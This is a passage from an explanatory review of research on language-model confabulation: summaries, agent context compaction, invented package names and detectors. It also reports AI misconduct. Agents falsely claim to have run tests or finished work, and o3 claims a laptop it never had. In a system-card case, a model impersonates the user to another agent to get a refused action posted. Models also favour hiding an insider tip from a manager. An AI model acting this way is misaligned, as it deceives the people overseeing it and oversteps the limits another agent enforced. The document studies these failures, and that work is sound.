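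### Summaries that claim too much

Models also overgeneralise source material, even when they have the full text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that turned a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general, changed a past finding into a present-tense statement, or added a recommendation.

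ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in this way in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude models did it least. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. For medical articles, the odds of such a conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

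The measure is strict, because a change of tense doesn't always make a claim false. The tests also ended in March 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a weak memory trace can't explain these errors, since the models had the original text in their context. They may have written the way summaries usually sound, following a schema for the form of a text rather than for its subject.

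### An agent that works from its own summary

Agents often have to summarise their own work. When a session outgrows the context window, many systems have a model condense the history and then continue from the summary alone. Developers call this compaction. The full log may still exist elsewhere, but the agent can no longer see it unless it has a way to look it up.

*You don't need long context* (2026) uses coin tosses to show that repeated compaction must eventually lose information. After *n* tosses there are 2^*n* possible sequences, but a summary of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2^*k* of them. Once *n* is greater than *k*, at least two sequences must share a summary, and the agent can't tell from that summary which one occurred.

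In practice, compaction causes trouble much sooner. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run of each task and had one of 12 models condense the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had used from that point. It solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

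Interruptions did more harm the later they came in a search for information. Agents solved 52.9% of search tasks when interrupted a quarter of the way through, but only 34.6% when interrupted at three quarters. On coding tasks, success instead rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, partly because the agent's earlier edits were still in the files, which compaction couldn't erase.

In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), roughly 90% of the failures that compaction caused came from summaries that left something out. The rest involved altered or invented information, sometimes together with an omission. In one case, an agent had correctly identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson, a famously small man at the 17th-century English court who also fitted the description. Another summary turned an instruction to remove a function from one file into an instruction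 to remove it everywhere.

An agent that has lost a result doesn't necessarily make one up, because it can often redo the work. People who misremember an office usually can't go back and check. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which nearly all attempts at a full summary failed, leaving agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average session grew from 22 turns to 30. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that agents repeated more of their earlier actions after compaction, in a test where they could look up anything they had lost. But in an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent guessed after a badly timed summary erased four facts it had already verified.

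A summary that sounds too certain may be more dangerous than one with a gap, because it gives the agent no reason to check. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the summary had presented an open question as settled in more than half of the runs that stopped early without solving the task. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such an error from the summary alone. An agent that reads that the bug is in the date parser can't tell whether a test showed this or the summariser assumed it. People have a similar problem with source monitoring when they remember an idea but not where it came from.

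This also makes it harder to say where a confabulation happened. An agent that repeats the claim about the date parser may be copying its context correctly, in which case it has made an ordinary error. If the summariser made up the claim to fill a gap, the confabulation is in the summary. The model can then repeat the claim in later summaries, because it writes each one partly from the last, much as people in a chain retell a story.

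These studies mostly measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they described their work accurately. They show that compaction creates gaps and sometimes fills them with plausible details, but they don't show how often those details appear in an agent's final report.

### When the analogy holds

The analogy with human memory is strongest when a model still has the gist of what happened but has lost the details. A coding agent might have a summary showing that it fixed a date parser and worked on the tests, but no longer have the test results. Unless it reruns the tests or states that the results are missing, its report is likely to describe the usual outcome of such jobs.

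The analogy is weakest when the model has a short, intact log in its context. A false report then needs another explanation, such as a miscount or a habit, learned in training, of claiming success. With a very long log, a model may confuse similar events, but the false details will often come from the log itself, so someone who knows only how coding jobs usually go would be unlikely to guess them.

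## How predictable the content of a confabulation is

People can sometimes predict the exact false answer a model will give, but most of the evidence supports weaker kinds of prediction. Researchers have found requests that usually lead models to make something up, made-up answers that one model keeps repeating, and made-up answers that several models share. The table separates four meanings of "predictable", using the example of a coding agent that has no record of its tests.

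| What is predictable | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| That a confabulation will occur | The agent will report some test result | Rates of confabulation for different requests and models |
| That one model will repeat it | The agent will write "all 212 tests passed" every time | Many answers from one model to the same request |
| That different models will share it | Agents built on other models will also write "all 212 tests passed" | Answers from several models, and an estimate of how often they would match by chance |
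| That an outsider can name it beforehand | A programmer who has seen only the task expects "all tests passed" | Predictions that predate the answers, and an estimate of how often they would come true by chance |

A confabulation can be consistent without being guessable in advance. For example, an agent might write "212" every time, but nobody could have predicted that number from knowing how coding jobs usually go.

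### Which requests lead models to make things up

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 270 flawed programming requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some were for an impossible algorithm, and others were for a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that doesn't exist. The models made something up in 54% of their answers and refused in 31%. The rate of making things up ranged from 23% to 90% across models.

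Outcomes depended more on the request than on the model. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, models went along with the mistake 14% of the time, compared with 94% when it named a plausible JavaScript package that didn't exist. Models also made things up more often when the request sounded like routine work, such as an example for internal documentation (64%), than when it came from someone learning the language (43%). Thirty-three requests led at least 16 of the 17 models to make something up, and ten led none of them to do so.

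These requests were traps, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. On 91 similar tasks that had a solution, the models made something up in only 5% of answers. Dasu and colleagues also wrote most of the false names into the requests, and the models added the details. When asked to use a nonexistent package called dotenv-vault-lite, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an installation command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. A programmer might have guessed these sections, because documentation for such packages usually has them.

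In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 12 systems, some of them models and some agents, to recommend skills by name. Skills are sets of written instructions that teach an agent a task. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names each system recommended matched no published skill. The average was 43.1% for real questions from developer forums and 29.4% for questions based on an existing skill.

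These percentages leave out how often a system recommended nothing. Claude Code gave no name for 90.9% of the prompts, but it invented 34.6% of the names it did give.

### One model repeating itself

Yuan and colleagues also sent 500 prompts to seven of the systems, ten times each. Whenever a system invented a name for a prompt, they counted how many of its ten answers contained its most frequent invention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.8, and in 53% of cases it gave the same false name all ten times. Open-weight models averaged 1.5 to 2.0, and the lowest possible count is 1, so they repeated their inventions very little.

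Counting exact names can miss a looser pattern. One prompt described a skill for fixing problems with a product called Retell AI. The skill's real name is "retellai-common-errors". At different temperatures, the model GLM-4.5 called it "retellai-troubleshooting", "retellai-troubleshooter", "fix-retell-ai" and "retellai-debug". These count as four separate inventions, but each combines the product's name with a word for solving problems. Someone who knew the task could have predicted that pattern more easily than any one of the names.

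A chain of thought also makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the model Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives *n* wrong answers, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, that probability is

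*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose a model gives five wrong answers to a problem, "12" three times and "15" twice. Then *C* is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4.

Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems and both model sizes. For the smaller model, *C* rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on science questions with four options. On the science questions, a model that chose at random among the three wrong options would score 0.33. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that both versions had got wrong at least twice, so differences in which problems each version got wrong don't fully explain it. However, many of these errors are probably failed calculations rather than confabulations, and nobody can tell from a high *C* which wrong answer to expect.

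### Why stable errors escape a detector

Farquhar and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on semantic entropy counts only arbitrary errors as confabulations, built a detector that looks for answers that vary. It asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

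*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Ten answers with ten different meanings give an entropy of about 2.3, and ten answers split evenly between two meanings give 0.69. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

This detector can therefore miss errors that come from a strong schema. If an agent has no test results but writes "all tests passed" every time because coding reports usually end that way, its entropy is as low as if it had copied the sentence from a log.

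Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. They asked four models trivia and science questions, then asked each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. They scored each detector by the probability that it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can do worse than chance because models sometimes vary their right answers, which then get a higher suspicion rating than an error that never changes.

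The problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found that larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation excludes stable errors, so their detector isn't meant to catch them. But anyone who uses the word more broadly can't take low entropy as a sign that a model hasn't confabulated. Kim and colleagues, who count an error as a confabulation only if the model stays wrong however they ask, found that existing detectors tended to miss such errors. Signals from inside the model revealed more about them than its answers did. But even their definition doesn't require the model to repeat the same wrong answer, so a model that confidently names a different wrong author each time would also qualify.

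When a model repeats the same error, that doesn't show that a schema caused it. The model may have learned a false fact from its training data, and it may repeat that fact however untypical it is. A schema can also produce answers that vary. When asked for the birthday of an obscure person, a model may give a different date each time, because its general knowledge of birthdays includes their format, a day and a month, but not that person's date.

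### Inventions that models share

A model may consistently make an error that other models don't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Studies of code show that different models share some kinds of error more than others. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) had six models write programs in the language Rust. Rust programmers call packages "crates", and a crate contains named sections called modules. The models often referred to a real module, such as "thread", as if it were a crate. Of these misplaced module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other false crate names.

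The errors that models shared most were therefore mainly real names in the wrong place. The software that extracted the names, rather than the models, may have caused a few of the shared errors. The most common false names include "tu32" and "thashset", which look like the Rust names "u32" and "HashSet" with a stray "t" in front.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found 2,282 package names that five models from four major developers invented while writing Python and JavaScript. All five models invented the same 104 of these names, just under 5%, but those 104 make up about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An earlier version of the paper listed 127 shared names. Churilov then rechecked them and found that 26 came from correct code.

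In Yuan and colleagues' study, 92.8% of the invented skill names came from only one of the 12 systems. Names shared by two or more systems accounted for 15.3% of all recommendations of invented skills. Some of the systems ran the same model, so not all of this overlap is between different models. Six models did independently invent "classification-model-builder", but a list of shared inventions would still miss most of the names that models make up, even if it covered many of the ones they use most.

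An early experiment suggests that models can also agree on fiction in ways that people can't anticipate. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, for example in physics, and to mark one of the four options as correct. Another model then tried to answer each question without seeing the mark. The models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. This rose to 86% if the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, although the second model never saw the paragraph.

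Option length explains part of this. After writing a paragraph, most models made the marked option the longest one in over half of their questions. But that alone can't produce a score of 86%. The researchers also tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. Models may therefore share tendencies that a person can't easily see, so a second model's agreement may not confirm that the first is right.

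### Four models and 300 writing systems

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) compared four models' knowledge of 300 writing systems. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether people write it from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. In 75 of these, they attributed a religious use to a script when Fukui's database recorded none.

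Four models that all get a two-choice question wrong must give the same answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four matching invented names. The number is still far above chance. The models answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the questions correctly, so if their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only five or six of the 3,000 items. Some of the excess is probably due to questions that are hard for every model.

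The errors seem to follow a schema in which unfamiliar scripts are old and sacred. In 137 of the 172 shared errors, the models attributed a feature to a script that lacks it, and in 35 they denied a feature that the script has, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. But the question about religion accounts for much of the difference. Without it, 97 shared errors remain and the ratio falls to 1.77 to 1. Fukui compares the ratio with an even split, which is a fair baseline only if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often.

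For each pair of models, Fukui compared which features they wrongly attributed more often than guessing would predict. The average correlation was 0.91 with the question about religion and 0.87 without it. This suggests that the models share tendencies on other features too, although this is based on only nine features.

Some of the supposed errors are also open to dispute. Fukui acknowledges that another researcher could reasonably have counted the Mongolian and Manchu scripts as religious, because people used them to copy Buddhist sutras. The question that most strongly supports the schema therefore also has the least certain answers. Specialists could help settle this by answering it again for all 300 scripts without seeing the models' answers.

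### Does every error fit some schema?

A sceptic could object that researchers can find a schema to fit almost any error once they have seen it. If an agent falsely reports that its tests passed, that fits the general knowledge that most finished jobs succeed, but a false report that a network problem stopped the tests would fit the knowledge that networks often cause trouble. Since researchers could have explained either report this way, the explanation didn't predict the one the agent gave.

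Invented package names often resemble real ones, but this may not mean that models adapt names they know. Leaving aside the misplaced modules, Zheng and colleagues found that 86% of the false crate names, counting repeats, were within five single-character changes of a real one. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 shared names were within two changes of a real package, though only 54 were within one, and concluded that little can be inferred from the resemblance. The Python and JavaScript registries hold about five million names, so a made-up name can easily resemble a real one by accident.

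Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing a model's answers with real ones. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, then asked both people and models to guess how various social groups would answer. People moderately exaggerated the real differences between groups. The models gave stereotyped guesses that had little connection to the real answers, even after training on those answers. The comparison shows which way the models erred, but nobody had to predict the models' guesses in advance.

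Even a prediction made in advance can be too vague. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses a philosophical theory to argue that models lack a human sense of time and should therefore produce anachronisms, such as "Aristotle studied under Galileo". It proposes a test for this and for several other kinds of failure. But a model could produce countless different anachronisms, so even if the prediction succeeded, a reader would know only what kind of error to expect.

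Researchers who write down specific predictions can find out when they are wrong. Althoubi recorded sixteen numerical predictions before running the analyses to test them, and five failed. Three of those failures each forced Althoubi to change a claim or remove it from the paper. The predictions were about statistics rather than the content of errors, but the same practice would work for content.

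### Naming the error in advance

The closest thing to such a test is in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). Vo, Dang and colleagues edited images of familiar things, for example by giving a chicken a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five models that can process images to count the legs or stripes. For each question, they had specified in advance the wrong answer they expected, usually from common knowledge, such as two legs for a chicken.

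The models gave the expected wrong answer 75.7% of the time and the right answer about 17% of the time, so roughly nine in ten of their wrong answers were the ones expected from common knowledge. The models knew the subjects well, since they answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On birds with an extra leg, they were right only 1% of the time. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from the edited pictures, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, which suggests that a familiar setting had made the models more likely to give the familiar answer.

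This is good evidence that an outsider can predict what some errors will be, but it leaves two gaps. The extra leg was in the image, so the experiment shows a schema overriding evidence, much as people remember a pan on the stove when it was on a stool. It doesn't show what a model will write when it has no evidence. The edits also usually changed a number by one, so a model that missed one item would often have given the expected answer too. Vo and colleagues could measure how often this happens by asking the same models to count the same number of parts on an unfamiliar object.

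No comparable test of models' written reports has turned up, though one may exist. To run one, researchers could take several hundred coding sessions with complete logs and remove the test results from the agent's context. Programmers who have seen only the task would write down the false claim they most expect in each report. The agent would then write its reports, and judges who hadn't seen the predictions would use the logs to list the false claims. For every report with at least one false claim, the researchers would check whether the predicted claim was on the judges' list.

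They would also need to know how often a prediction would come true by chance. "All tests passed" would match many reports whatever the task. To measure this, the researchers could compare each prediction with the report on a different task, chosen at random. If *h* is the share of predictions that match the right report and *b* is the share that match a random one, the programmers' knowledge of the task achieved

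(*h* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

of the improvement that was possible. For example, if 60% of predictions match the right report and 45% match a random one, the result is 27%.

A result near zero would mean that knowing the particular task didn't help. The programmers might still have a useful general schema for coding reports. To test that, researchers could mix each false claim with three others written to sound equally plausible, and ask the programmers which one the agent made. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and would rarely score above 31% on 200 reports.

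Asking another language model to make the predictions would also be useful, since Zhou and colleagues found that models guessed each other's made-up answers much better than people did. If another model succeeded where the programmers failed, the agent's confabulations would be predictable, but a programmer reading its report still couldn't tell which claims to doubt.

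## Reports of what the model did or chose

A model asked about its past actions can take the details of its answer from a record in its context, a schema, or the question itself. Researchers can find out which source it relies on by removing the record, planting a false one, or asking a question with a false premise.

### Code run on an imaginary laptop

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI systems, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 model writes a chain of thought before it answers. The testers had given it no way to run code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it said it had run the code on its own laptop, a 2021 MacBook Pro, and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it tended to defend them and invent more details.

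o3's claim to have used a laptop fits a schema of a human programmer at work. Programmers who give someone a number have often run a short script and pasted in the result, and o3 had learned from a great deal of writing by such people. The schema also includes excuses for a wrong number, since people make mistakes when they copy numbers. Someone who knew all this could perhaps have predicted that o3 would claim to use a laptop, though hardly the laptop's year. But nobody did, so the case illustrates the schema explanation without testing it.

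Transluce suggested one reason why o3 lacked information about its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's software discards the chain of thought after each answer, so when a user later asks how o3 got a number, the model can read the number but not the reasoning behind it. o3 could have said this, but it described how a programmer might have got the number.

Testers can also create such gaps on purpose. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with two sets of 500 prompts. One set called for tools that the model didn't have, such as a way to run code or read files. The other referred to missing material, such as an attachment that wasn't included. If a model reports a result from a tool it didn't have, the result must be made up, so testers don't need to check a log.

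### How often agents misreport their work

A chatbot's claim to own a laptop is obviously false, but coding agents can run tests, so an agent's claim to have run them may be true. Someone has to compare the agent's report with the log to find out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the lowest rate of false reports. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for training sessions in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The classifier flagged 0.18% of sessions, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a shared set of training tasks. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed others. The rates also cover training sessions, not work for users.

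According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card listed dishonest code summary rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other studies found much higher rates than Anthropic's 0.18%, partly because they counted different things.

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1 | Training sessions whose final report clearly contradicted the work | 0.18% |
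| Digital Applied, on Fable 5 | Dishonest summaries of code | 4.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, on real development sessions | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Misleading reports among runs that left a required file unread | 59% to 96%, depending on the model |

The 0.18% is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent did all its work, while the 59% to 96% covers only runs in which it skipped some. An agent could therefore give few false reports overall and still usually give one when it has skipped something. A programmer deciding whether to trust "all tests passed" needs both rates.

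Newer Claude models seem to misreport their work less often. In simulated scenarios, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. But the remaining failures can be hard to notice. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises problems Anthropic found in 886 real sessions with the previous model, Mythos 5. The model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

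A false report can also involve a very small detail. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt an agent to cheat. The model's replies seemed so honest that peralice at first thought the automated graders had flagged some of them by mistake. In fact, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. peralice calls the work very tentative, but the model had written the code itself, so a missing record is unlikely to explain the false claim.

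### A secret number with no choice behind it

Some reports describe an event that never took place. Suppose a user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The model writes "DONE", without a chain of thought. Later the user asks which number it chose, and it answers "7".

The model hadn't chosen 7 when it wrote "DONE". Its weights are fixed, so its activations depend only on the text in its context. Before the final question, that text is the same in every game, consisting of the request followed by "DONE". If the model answers "3" the next time, the difference arose when the software drew the answer at random. Unlike a person, who can remember a number without writing it down, this model had nowhere to keep a number that differed from one game to the next.

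*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later answer as evidence of an earlier choice. Even if a model answered "7" every time, this wouldn't prove that it had chosen 7 in advance, because the later question becomes part of the context before the model answers and can affect which number it favours.

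Shkolnikov tested this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When the model was later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten options.

In the control condition, the instructions also contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed under the chosen option instead of its position, both models gave the right value in all 160 cases. They could therefore report a secret choice reliably when their context contained one.

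In another condition, the software rather than the experimenter supplied the choice, drawing an option at random from the model's own probabilities and adding it to the conversation. The model then favoured that option in about 99% of cases. Similarly, once the model has written the answer "7", its later answers are likely to agree with it. A user who asks twice and gets the same number might easily take this as confirmation.

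Shkolnikov also asked the models to explain their choices. When a choice had come from a random draw, the models gave a reason for it anyway. When the instructions had told them which option to choose and why (it was even-numbered), they repeated that reason. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but the comparison shows that the models could report a reason when there was one.

The same argument applies when a model seems to change its mind. In an earlier study, Luo and colleagues repeatedly asked a model about a secret it was supposed to be keeping, and took its changing answers as a sign that its belief was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the model had made no choice, but almost none when the context contained a choice.

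In these games, a question such as "Which option did you choose?" implied that the model had already chosen one, and the model gave an answer that fit. A programmer could easily imply the same thing by asking a coding agent which fix it had in mind before it opened the files. If the agent wrote down a plan that is still in its context, it can report that plan. Otherwise, it may choose a fix only as it answers.

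### Choice blindness in people and models

People can also report choices they never made. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, then showed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

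In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar effect with text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In four of the comparisons, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap only 9% of the time. One had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

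Some participants who didn't object to the swap seem to have kept some memory of their original choice, because the reasons they gave matched it. Nine who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Other participants gave reasons based on the answer on the screen, as if it had replaced their own choice.

Wu then gave 15 language models 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose one answer from each pair and explained why. The experimenter calmly replied as though the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to say more. For example, if the model had chosen B, the experimenter might say, "Great, so you preferred Response A." Nine models almost always caught the mistake, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

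This was a much easier test than the one people took, because the models could reread their first reply. Wu therefore repeated it with a first reply that contained only the choice, such as "B". DeepSeek-R1 now accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, but six still caught it almost every time.

DeepSeek-R1 often followed the experimenter's claim even though the letter recording its choice was still in its context. Wu suggests that some models compare such a claim with the wording of their earlier reasons, while others go back to the original answers. A model may also treat the claim as a harmless slip and do what the experimenter asks. In either case, the question led to the false report, much as the word "smashed" influenced what Loftus and Palmer's students reported.

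In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims. In the case it missed, the model had chosen Response B for steering the conversation towards practical steps, and had called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the experimenter said that it had preferred A, the model reversed its account, even though its original reasons were still in its context. It praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

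Wu also tested open pressure, where the experimenter didn't misstate the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of changing preference was 91.4%. Most of these models had reliably corrected a false claim about their choice, so they could find the record of what they had chosen, and they changed their preference because the experimenter disagreed with it.

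This high rate therefore doesn't measure false memory. A model that outputs "You're right, A is better" may still be able to identify B as its first choice. But the high rate does make an agent's concessions harder to interpret. If an agent says it ran the tests, then apologises for not running them when a programmer asks "Are you sure?", either statement could be false, and the programmer would still have to check the log.

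A visible record can also make a model look more certain than it is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". It never changed a visible answer without contrary advice.

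The model's answers were therefore more consistent when it could read what it had already written. An agent that repeats the same account of its work may also be relying on its earlier text. A researcher could test this by hiding the first account and asking again. Even if the two accounts match, both can be wrong if they come from the same strong schema.

### Words swapped while the model is writing

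Researchers can also alter a model's record of its own words before the model continues writing, because that record is only the text in its context. The model has no separate log of which tokens it favoured or which ones the sampling software picked.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) altered the output of 19 open-weight models while they answered simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Three of the 19 models also classified the replies by majority vote.

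In 1% to 46% of the affected replies, depending on the model, the model remarked that a word was out of place. In fewer than 0.1% of all replies, the model said that a word had been substituted. Most replies became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word, though 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer.

When models did comment on the odd word, they usually explained it in a way that would make sense for a person. One said it had been trying to be playful. In another case, "Rowboat" appeared after the model had correctly given the number of days in a week, and the model apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" A third model suggested that the user had made a typo. These explanations draw on general knowledge of why odd words appear in conversations. The first two models also claimed an intention they never had, since the software had inserted the word.

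Cetoli also measured how much the swaps disturbed the models' predictions, using surprisal. If a model gives a token probability *p*, the token's surprisal is

*s* = −ln *p*

so a less probable token has a higher surprisal. In the eight tokens after a swap, average surprisal was higher than in an undisturbed answer for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. The largest rise means that tokens after a swap were typically about 1.7 times less probable. But strange text makes the next words harder to predict whatever its origin. The rise shows that the swap affected the models, not that they had recognised it as interference.

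It is also not obvious that a model should have suspected a swap. In ordinary text, an odd word is much more likely to be a typing mistake or a joke than the result of software secretly replacing words, so "That may be a typo" would have been a sensible guess. The problem is that some models presented a guess as an account of what they had meant to write.

Cetoli never asked the models whether anyone had interfered, so they may have been able to report more than they did. In studies that Cetoli cites, researchers altered a model's chain of thought, asked whether it had changed, and found modest rates of detection. Asking directly has its own problem, however, because models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether they detected something. Cetoli's benchmark also included no frontier models.

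### Filling a gap or following a rewarded habit?

If a coding agent reports that all tests passed when it ran none, the wording of the report doesn't show why. The agent may have filled a gap in its account with the usual outcome. Its training may have rewarded claims of success so often that it now makes them regardless of what happened. It may also be lying to reach some goal.

The circumstances of a false report sometimes make one explanation more likely. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!" It then reset the counter. The invention served no obvious goal, so it looks like a confabulation.

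In another session, a second agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new agent and wrote to it in the user's name, claiming that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had written only "post". Fable 5.1 had noted in its chain of thought that the new agent might treat such a message as the user's instruction, so the false claim was much more likely a lie than a confabulation. Anthropic's monitoring found such cases in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

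Most false reports come without such a note, so researchers would need to change the situation and see whether the reports change. They could collect sessions in which the tests failed, and either leave the result in the agent's context or remove it. They could also vary what a programmer would normally expect, for example by using old test suites with known faults, which usually produce some failures. The two explanations predict different reports under these changes.

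| What the agent has to go on | If it only fills gaps from schemas | If it has a rewarded habit of claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| The failed result is still in its context | It reports the failure | It often claims success |
| The result is missing, and such tests usually pass | It claims success | It claims success |
| The result is missing, and such tests usually fail | It reports failures | It claims success |

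Only the first and last rows can distinguish the explanations, but many ordinary coding jobs fit the middle row. Both explanations could also partly apply to the same agent, because training might teach it to fill gaps with good news. It would then report a failure it could see but claim success whenever the result was missing, even where failure was the norm.

Researchers could test for lying by varying whether a false report would fool anyone. Shkolnikov had the same two open-weight models play Alpha, an automated trader that had used a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. The instructions indicated either that Amy already knew about the tip or that she knew only what Alpha reported. The tip was in the context in both cases, so the models did not have to invent missing information.

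The models favoured concealment more strongly when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. On positively worded questions the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but on negatively worded ones it was only 8 points and 1 point. A follow-up experiment didn't establish that the models were responding to what Amy would believe.

A schema could also produce this result. Guilty traders in stories about insider trading often deny everything to a manager who suspects nothing, and a model continuing such a story might do the same. The experiment makes it unlikely that the model simply failed to find the record, but it doesn't show that the model had a deceptive goal of its own.

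Researchers would also need more than one answer from each session, because a single false report can be due to chance. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log in their context. They sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability, because the software happened to draw the less likely word. With the usual sampling settings, a false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five answers in those cases was false. A rewarded habit of falsely claiming success should make such claims more common across many draws.

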